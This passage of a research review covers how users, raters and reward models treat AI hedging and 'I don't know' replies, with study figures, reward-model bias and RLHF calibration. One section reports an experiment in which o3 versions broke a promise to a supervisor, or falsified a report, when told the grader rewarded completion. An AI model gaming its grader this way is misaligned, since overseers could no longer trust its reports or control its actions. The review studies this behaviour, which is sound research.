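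The pointer also helps only if people leave the chat to follow it. In the medical experiment on hedging, participants who saw only plain answers rarely clicked a link, but they already had an answer. People who are refused an answer have more reason to click.

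## Do users value abstention more once they see the outcomes?

Abstention mainly benefits users by sparing them false answers, but users can't see this benefit unless they find out what they avoided. In the three main experiments on no-answer replies, participants didn't learn during the task which answers were right, so they had little chance to give a system credit for abstaining. Other researchers have tried to help people judge AI answers by changing the wording, paying them for accuracy or revealing the outcomes. Almost all of them tested definite or hedged answers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people would treat a system that gives no answer.

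### How far people overestimate accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its internal probabilities, but did not show it to participants.

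They compared people's estimates with the models' confidence in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To find it, they sorted $N$ answers into groups by confidence and calculated

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m-\text{accuracy}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

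| | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
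| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

People who read the models' default explanations of multiple-choice answers misjudged how likely the answers were to be correct by more than 25 points on average, mostly by overestimating. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated the two fairly well. The models' usual wording therefore left out information that users could have used.

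In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A well-explained guess may therefore have an advantage over a brief admission of ignorance, whether or not the guess is right.

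### What better wording repairs

The last column of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. The researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their actual confidence, then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched it. In the multiple-choice experiments, matching closed 71% of the gap in calibration between people and GPT-3.5, and 48% of the gap for PaLM 2. It closed between 35% and 65% of the gap in discrimination across the three models.

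These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the three wordings to give the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 20 points instead of 15, which is still better than with default explanations. The approach also needs a model whose confidence is informative. Poelitz and colleagues tested a puzzle-playing AI whose uncertainty signal barely identified its errors, and hedges based on that signal helped little.

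Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants knew too little to do better than the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. So users who know that an answer is doubtful, or who get no answer, still need a way to find a better one, such as another source.

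### Paying people to be careful

If people accept wrong answers out of carelessness, money might make them more cautious. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI, which almost always answered these questions incorrectly. The table shows how often participants declined.

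| | No AI | AI available | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI available, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The largest drop, from 44% to 3%, comes from a study that did not pay for accuracy. In the last three studies, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among people with AI available, payment raised the share who declined by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in Study 2 and by a significant 6 points or so in Studies 3 and 4. Even with payment, they declined far less often than people without AI. The results were much the same in Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

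With these payments, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 1/2. In Study 3, paid participants with AI answered 92% of the questions but got 16% of all questions right, so about one in six of their answers was correct. If every other answer counted as wrong, they lost about 6 cents per question and those without AI lost about half a cent, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

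People's confidence helps explain why payment did so little, since payment gives them a reason to avoid answers they doubt but doesn't help them judge which answers to doubt. In Study 2, paid participants with AI rated their confidence in their answers at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without AI. If these ratings are read as probabilities of being correct, answering seemed worth the risk to participants with AI but not to those without it.

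Payment did help somewhat in Study 3, reducing the number of times people asked the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raising the share of questions they got right from 11% to 16%. But the experiments measured whether people admitted their own ignorance, not what they thought of an AI that admits it. Marcoccia and colleagues also did not include an AI that said "I don't know", so it is unclear whether such a reply would leave people as willing to admit ignorance as they are without AI.

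### What feedback repairs

Feedback can change beliefs directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested its effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by giving an AI assistant a good or a bad record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. The researchers instructed it to argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Some participants in the first two experiments instead had an assistant that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded people to switch.

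| | Right in the first four | Wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they followed the assistant with the good record much more often, but without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. Experiment 3 is the most convincing because the researchers randomly assigned participants to feedback, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

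People without feedback had some awareness of the errors. In Experiment 2, they rated an assistant with a perfect record as saying incorrect things less often than the other assistants (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). But this impression had no visible effect on whether they followed the assistant in the last conversation. A system that avoided errors might likewise get slightly better ratings without making people more likely to follow it.

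Feedback did not fully teach people to discount an unreliable assistant. On the final question of Experiment 1, which people felt unsure about, 61% switched to the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, so people may find ordinary chatbot errors easier to resist.

Feedback can also make people too trusting. In Experiment 3, the final question was the one that people had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always got it wrong. With feedback, the assistant with a perfect record of four right answers persuaded 67% of people to abandon their correct answer, compared with 38% without feedback. A record helps people choose between systems, but it doesn't show whether the next answer is right, so even a reliable system needs to signal when it is uncertain.

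It is less certain that a good record raises trust above its starting level, which an abstaining system would need to be rewarded. Jones and colleagues found that trust mostly started high and fell when errors came to light. In their fourth experiment, AI assistants with no record yet persuaded people 83% of the time in the first conversation, and those with a perfect record persuaded them 90% of the time in the last. The rise was not significant, but about three quarters of the first arguments were for the right answer, compared with half of the last ones. An exploratory comparison that accounted for this difference found a rise from 74% to 90%. If trust starts near its maximum, a careful system will benefit mainly by keeping trust that less careful ones lose.

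### After a confident error

A betting game shows how long such a loss can last. In the experiments in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played 60 rounds. In each round they saw a question with a made-up premise, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the outcome.

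In the ordinary game, 30% of the answers were wrong, but the wrong answers had lower confidence (20 to 55%) than the right ones (45 to 85%). Despite the errors, people bet more as they learned what the percentages meant. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people value doubt once they see the outcomes, and its result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' games, in which players learned to use reliable hedges.

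Another group played ten ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with 70 to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary rounds. These players later bet about 5 cents per round, compared with 7 cents in the group that never saw such errors. A single confident error had no significant effect, and more than five did not lower bets further.

Recovery was slow and uneven. In one comparison, players who had seen five confident errors judged 90% of answers correctly in the last 20 rounds, compared with 92% for players who had seen none. They had largely relearned how to read the system, but they still bet only 5.3 cents per round, while the other group bet 6.8. Since players could also bet that an answer was wrong, the low bets may reflect doubt about their own reading of the percentages as much as distrust of the AI.

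Too little confidence also did harm. When the system gave five right answers with only 10 to 40% confidence, players' trust, as measured by their later bets, fell less than it did after five confident errors. But their winnings fell almost as much, from 5.2 cents per round to 4.2, compared with 4.0 after the confident errors.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics and trivia questions and made the AI confidently wrong on only one kind, bets on that kind fell by about 0.9 cents and bets on the other by about 0.5. A system that abstained on a weak subject might therefore keep users' trust on its strong ones, although the experiment did not test abstention.

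### When one outcome overrides the label

People may pay much less attention to a chatbot's stated confidence if they see only one answer and then learn whether it was right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people in the United States a screenshot of one chatbot reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some replies came with a label or percentage showing high or low confidence, some with sources, some with sources and words of confidence or doubt, and some with none of these.

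Before learning the outcome, people rated high-confidence replies 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence replies 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong replies differed by about the same amount. The type of indicator also had small effects on trust and overall impressions of the chatbot.

These differences between indicators disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right reply and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. But the test compared types of indicator, and each type that expressed confidence included both high and low levels, so the result does not show that people ignore whether a wrong answer came with a warning.

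In a separate analysis, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points when the reply had carried a high-confidence label and 0.41 points when it had carried a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But trust tended to start higher after a high-confidence label, so the larger drop need not mean that people ended up trusting the chatbot less. People also cannot learn from a single screenshot whether the labels are reliable over time, whereas they could in the betting game.

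People disagree about what a confidence label means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so users didn't need to check it themselves. Someone who reads the label this way will probably see a confident error as a broken promise, while someone who reads "85%" as a probability should expect about three errors in 20 such answers.

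### What feedback cannot show about a missing answer

Users who learn the outcome can judge a hedged answer more easily than an abstention. If a system says "I'm not sure, but I think it's 1 January" and the date proves wrong, the user can see that the doubt was justified. If the system gives no answer, learning the right date doesn't tell the user whether it would have got the date wrong, and they may conclude that it should have known. Backus and Little's proposal to check whether a question was answerable doesn't help here, because an abstention looks worse when somebody else can find the answer.

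The user can still judge an abstaining system by the answers it does give, but only after checking many of them. The system in the earlier example would give nine correct and nine false answers to 18 questions. If it withholds four of the false ones, 64% of its remaining answers are right, compared with 50% if it abstains at random. Suppose a user initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the system is selective by 0.64/0.50, or about 1.3, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.36/0.50, or about 0.7. If the system is selective, the user would need to check about 70 answers, on average, to become 95% sure of it.

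By comparison, one checked answer was enough to tell Jones and colleagues' two assistants apart, since one was always right at first and the other always wrong. Their results show that people can learn from an extreme difference within four conversations. None of these experiments shows whether people would notice the smaller improvement that abstention usually brings.

### How often users learn the outcome

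Jones and colleagues give several reasons why prompt, clear feedback is probably rare outside the laboratory. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they are unlikely to notice errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear. A job application can fail for many reasons besides a chatbot's advice, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

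Users do catch some errors. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. Most said they checked answers at least sometimes, but only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. Unless users choose well which answers to check, they will miss many errors and catch mostly the obvious ones.

Whether people check an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, predicted this better than the properties of the answers did.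 People who already trust chatbots are therefore less likely to get the feedback that might change their minds.

Users who checked an answer did not always learn the truth. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, but found no such link for ordinary web searches.

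## Do human raters and reward models mark down uncertainty?

A bias against expressed uncertainty can become stronger or weaker when a reward model is trained on raters' choices, and again when a system is trained on that model's scores with RLHF. Finding the bias among raters therefore doesn't prove that the finished system has learned it.

### What raters choose

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for words expressing doubt or certainty. Each record pairs a chosen reply with a rejected one. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but significant difference. About 53% of the replies with hedges were rejected, compared with the 50% expected if hedging made no difference.

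In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with phrases such as "I'm certain". Raters seem to like plain statements best, and players in the trivia task read these as confident even without such phrases.

Even this small penalty may reflect less accurate or less complete replies rather than the hedging itself, because a model probably hedges more on questions it answers poorly. The datasets don't contain matched replies that differ only in the hedge.

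Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) came closer to isolating tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some texts cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark errors in the texts. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

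| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The error rate crowdworkers reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious texts, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only 300 texts across five styles. Still, the pattern suggests that raters may reward bluffing both because they dislike doubt and because they miss errors when the wording is assertive.

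More assertive texts also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good texts may simply sound more assertive.

In a separate experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, much more than factual errors did. Their refusal category includes both policy refusals and no-answer replies, and none of the tasks was a factual question, so this is only indirect evidence of how raters judge "I don't know".

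### How choices become scores

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If reply A has the score $r_A$ and reply B has the score $r_B$, the formula predicts that raters will choose A with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 point predicts that 73% will choose A, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust it to minimize the average of

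$$-\ln P(\text{chosen reply beats rejected reply})$$

over all the comparisons. This quantity is large when the reward model gives the rejected reply a much higher score. If a share $q$ of raters prefers A, the lead that fits best is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

These leads determine the answer threshold. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer a correct answer to a no-answer reply, and 30% prefer a false answer to a no-answer reply. With the no-answer reply at 0, the correct answer scores $\ln 9$, or 2.20, and the false answer scores $\ln\frac{3}{7}$, or −0.85. The threshold is then 0.85/(2.20 + 0.85), or 28%. If more than half of raters prefer the false answer, it scores above the no-answer reply and the threshold falls below zero, so guessing scores better on average than not answering at any probability of being right.

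The formula depends only on differences between scores, and it can't show why raters preferred a reply. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, however much data there is. If hedged replies in the data also tend to be worse, a reward model that penalizes hedging may fit the choices as well as one that penalizes errors. The first model could then mark down a hedge even when the doubt is justified.

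### What user ratings would teach a system

The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected put the answer threshold below zero, and two of their statistical models show how far below. In the model of the four groups that received no-answer replies, definite answers scored 1.94 points higher than those replies. In the other model, which covered all five groups but excluded no-answer replies, correct answers scored 0.75 points higher than false ones.

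Half of the definite answers were false, so a false answer should score half of 0.75, or about 0.375 points, below the average definite answer. It therefore beats a no-answer reply by 1.94 − 0.375, or about 1.57 points. A correct answer beats it by 1.94 + 0.375, or about 2.32. With the no-answer reply at 0, the answer threshold is

$$\frac{0-1.57}{2.32-1.57}\approx -2.1.$$

A system trained on these ratings would therefore score higher by guessing than by giving no answer, however unlikely the guess was to be right. For guessing to score higher only when the chance of being right exceeded 1/2, a developer would have to add 1.94 points to the score of every no-answer reply, nearly half the range of the five-point scale.

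The calculation combines gaps from two statistical models fitted to different sets of replies. This matters little here, because false answers also scored higher on average in each of the four groups, by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

Other assumptions are more doubtful. The calculation treats ratings as rewards, although participants never chose between two replies. It also assumes that the system's guesses would be as believable as the false answers in the experiment, and that paid raters would react as these users did. Participants' ratings of the whole system hardly changed when it abstained, so training on those ratings would create a much weaker incentive to guess. But RLHF normally uses judgments of single replies.

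### How reward models score doubt

In an early test, Zhou and colleagues used a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on the four preference datasets to score openings of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful openings corresponds to a prediction that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The bias in the preference data was far smaller. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the test varied only a few words while the datasets contain whole replies, but a reward model may exaggerate a mild preference when two replies are otherwise the same.

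In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence instead of hedges. They added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When a bad reply had high confidence and a good one had low confidence, the reward models became much worse at picking the good one.

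Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four of which were near the top of a standard ranking, on questions about school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The direct answers were worded "The answer is X", and the hedged answers were worded "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five reward models they tested scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones on average. When the correct answer was hedged, the share of questions on which the models ranked it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

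The table gives the results before and after the researchers' fix. The names show who developed each reward model or which language model it builds on, and the number is its size in billions of parameters. The first two columns of figures are averages over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Prefers the hedged wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy lost to a hedge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
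| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

OpenAssistant's model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested, lost the least accuracy, but it had picked the correct answer only about half the time to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Skywork-Llama-8B led the ranking, yet on the mathematics questions it preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one almost three times in four. The one exception to the general pattern was AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

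If the direct version of an answer scores higher than the hedged one whether the answer is right or wrong, hedging never raises a language model's expected score, however likely the model is to be wrong. Similarly, abstaining never raises the expected score when the answer threshold is below zero. Under the ideal ranking, hedging would raise the expected score once the chance of error was high enough.

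### Removing the direction for doubt

The repair builds on the idea that a model represents some concepts as directions in its internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a text. It has three steps:

1. Run the reward model on pairs of replies that differ only in the hedge, and record the activations $\mathbf{h}$ from which it calculates its score.
2. Subtract the average activations for direct replies from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging.
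3. For each new reply, remove the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along this direction, and calculate the score from what remains:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the part along $\mathbf{p}$ disappears completely. The method requires no retraining and only a few hundred examples per dataset.

The repair almost eliminated the accuracy lost to hedging, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. But the repaired models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 46 to 70% of the time, while an ideal reward model would always prefer it. The repair mostly removes the penalty for hedging, but doesn't fully train reward models to distinguish when hedging is appropriate. The repaired models made this distinction to some extent. They usually preferred the direct version of a correct answer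 when they could identify it as correct, and tended to prefer the hedged version when they couldn't.

The right strength for the repair depends on the model. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the reward model's preferred label matched the answer's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because those directions contained useful information about correctness as well as bias. Removing them at half strength kept the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35.

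The researchers also did not train a language model with the repaired scores to see whether it would hedge more. Lamparth and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, show why that test matters. They trained a small language model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted points for long replies because they suspected the reward model favored them. This shortened the replies but increased the effect of another bias, as the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly.

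Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere. The trained language model produces different replies from those in the test, so researchers have to examine the model's own output. A repair for hedging could therefore pass the usual tests and still make a model vague or long-winded, for example.

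### From scores to behavior

In the last step, developers train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of a reply $y$ and $R(y)$ is its score, the ideal result of this training gives the reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

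In theory, this step can turn raters' slight preference for plain replies into a model that almost never hedges. Suppose that raters choose a plain reply over a hedged one 53% of the time, so the plain reply scores 0.12 points higher. A model that starts by hedging half of its replies would hedge 23% of them with $\beta=0.1$, and only about 0.25% with $\beta=0.02$. Real training stops well before this theoretical result, and the effect depends on how developers scale the scores, but a weak bias in the preference data could still have a large effect on the finished model.

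Comparisons of models before and after RLHF seem to support this. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while a version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often. Leng and colleagues found that models stated a wide range of confidence levels on common-sense questions before RLHF, but mostly high ones afterward. These comparisons can't separate the raters' bias from everything else that changed during RLHF, such as the choice of questions.

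Leng and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, comparing two training runs that differed only in the reward model. In both runs, they asked the model to state its confidence in some of its replies. One run used an ordinary reward model, and the other used a version recalibrated to reward high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it answered without showing its reasoning.

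| Questions | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | With stated confidence | With stated confidence and recalibrated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| Science | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| Popular misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

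The recalibrated reward model led to lower error on all six kinds of question. Since the last two columns differ only in the reward model, this is good evidence that how a reward model scores confidence affects the confidence of the system it trains. But ordinary RLHF, in which the model did not state its confidence during training, lowered the error on four of the six, so RLHF doesn't always make calibration worse. The harm appeared mainly when the reward model could score statements of confidence directly.

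Another result counts against the idea that a biased reward model necessarily makes a model more overconfident. In the experiment on reply length, Lamparth and colleagues also trained the model without a length penalty. Its expressed confidence stayed at its starting level, although the reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, strongly favors direct answers. The starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and may have become confident during that earlier training.

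Overconfidence can also come from training on questions that always have an answer. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" instead. Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. The paper attributes this to training on tasks where a correct answer exists, but doesn't test that explanation. If it is right, models could learn to guess even if people had no dislike of doubt. Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining could have the same effect.

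The evidence is thus strongest for the link between the reward model and the trained system, and weaker for the link between raters and the reward model. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would ask ordinary raters and raters who accept justified doubt to choose between the same replies, then train two otherwise identical systems, one on each group's choices.

### Would better feedback solve the problem?

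The bias of untrained raters matters less if developers can correct it. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, and Zhou and colleagues suggest teaching raters about their bias against uncertainty. Neither group tested its proposal. Paying raters for accuracy may have little effect on its own, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that such payments hardly stopped people from accepting wrong AI answers.

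Instructions change ratings, and they can favor guessing. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters gave specific errors more weight in their overall rating when they had to look for those errors first. On the same form, raters had to mark the refusal of a reasonable request as an error, but a poor attempt at an answer was explicitly allowed. A rater who followed these instructions would have marked an honest "I don't know" as a refusal, and could have missed the factual error in a confident guess.

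Fact-checking would remove the advantage that false answers get from looking true. Based on the ratings from Nahar and colleagues, a developer would have to deduct more than 1.57 points from each false answer just to raise the answer threshold above zero. Raising it to 1/2 would take a deduction of about 3.9 points, almost the entire range of the scale. Fact-checking therefore works better if the checkers also give credit for abstaining.

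Comparisons could make it easier to rank replies correctly, because a checker can choose a reply that gives no answer over a false one. However, if every checker agrees on the ranking, the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't determine the distances between the scores, so developers would still have to set the answer threshold another way.

Rewards for calibration try to do this. Besides recalibrating the reward model, Leng and colleagues tested a method that leaves it unchanged. It removes the statement of confidence from a reply, scores the rest as $\hat r$, and then adjusts the score to

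$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of scores and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that is 1 point better than average gains 0.8 points if the model states 90% confidence, and one that is 1 point worse loses 0.8 points.

This method usually lowered calibration error too, but the adjustment is linear in $s$. The reward is therefore highest at 100% stated confidence when a reply is expected to be better than average, and at 0% when it is expected to be worse. A model that fully exploited this would stop stating intermediate levels of confidence, such as 70%. The method also measures quality by the reward model's own score, which can be high for a convincing error. Rewards based on checked answers, such as those He and colleagues used to train a model to follow a stated threshold, avoid this problem but need questions with known answers.

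### Models that learn to please the grader

Correcting the feedback might not be enough if a model learns to produce whatever it predicts graders will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on made-up documents about what an automatic grader rewards. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

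The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

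Admitting that a task can't be done within the rules is like admitting that one doesn't know an answer, because both are honest responses that leave the user without the result they asked for. A model that behaved this way with questions would express doubt where it believed graders rewarded doubt, and guess where it believed they rewarded answers. Its calibration in tests would be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. But Højmark and colleagues studied automatic graders and mostly coding tasks, and did not test whether models hedge or say "I don't know" to please a human rater.

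## Do users vote against or leave systems that refuse?

Ordinary users also judge AI systems when they vote on replies, continue or end conversations, and choose between products. These reactions may not agree, since a user may vote against a reply but continue the conversation, or end it and return the next day. Most of the evidence is about policy refusals, so it applies only indirectly to "I don't know".

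### Votes between unnamed models

On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt. Pasch sorted 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest. The classifier was right 88% of the time on replies it had not seen.

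Pasch separates "ethical" refusals, which this reference calls policy refusals, from "technical" refusals, in which a model declines because it lacks the information or ability. Some replies mention an ethical concern or a technical limit but still attempt the task.

| Reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
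| Ethical caveat, then an attempt | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical caveat, then an attempt | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Policy refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Users voted against both kinds of refusal, but technical refusals won twice as often as policy refusals. Replies with technical caveats, which resemble hedged answers, did only slightly worse than ordinary replies. This ranking stayed much the same after Pasch adjusted for the models, reply length and how closely the replies matched the prompt. A policy refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 38 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21, and a caveat by 7 to 10.

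Technical refusals are the closest category to no-answer replies, but they include different reasons for not answering. Pasch's example is a model that can't give the current price of gold because it has no live data. Users may forgive a missing tool more readily than ignorance of a fact that other models know. The 16% win rate for technical refusals is therefore not the win rate of "I don't know" replies alone.

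The votes also don't show whether users prefer a false answer to no answer, because Pasch did not check which answers were right. Technical refusals won 13% of the time. Suppose they never beat a right answer. If a third of the ordinary replies were false, the refusals must have beaten 39% of those. If only 13% were false, the refusals must have beaten all of them. The same win rate could therefore come from users who often prefer a false answer to a refusal or from users who never do.

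Arena votes feed a widely cited ranking, so developers have a reason to care about the penalty for refusing. According to Pasch's regression, a technical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 21 points and raises the chance of losing by 16. If a tie counts as half a win, each refusal lowers the model's expected score on that prompt by about 19 points. A model that would otherwise score 50% against its rivals would score about 44% if it declined 30% of prompts. This is a clear disadvantage, but it would be smaller for a model that withheld mainly its worst answers.

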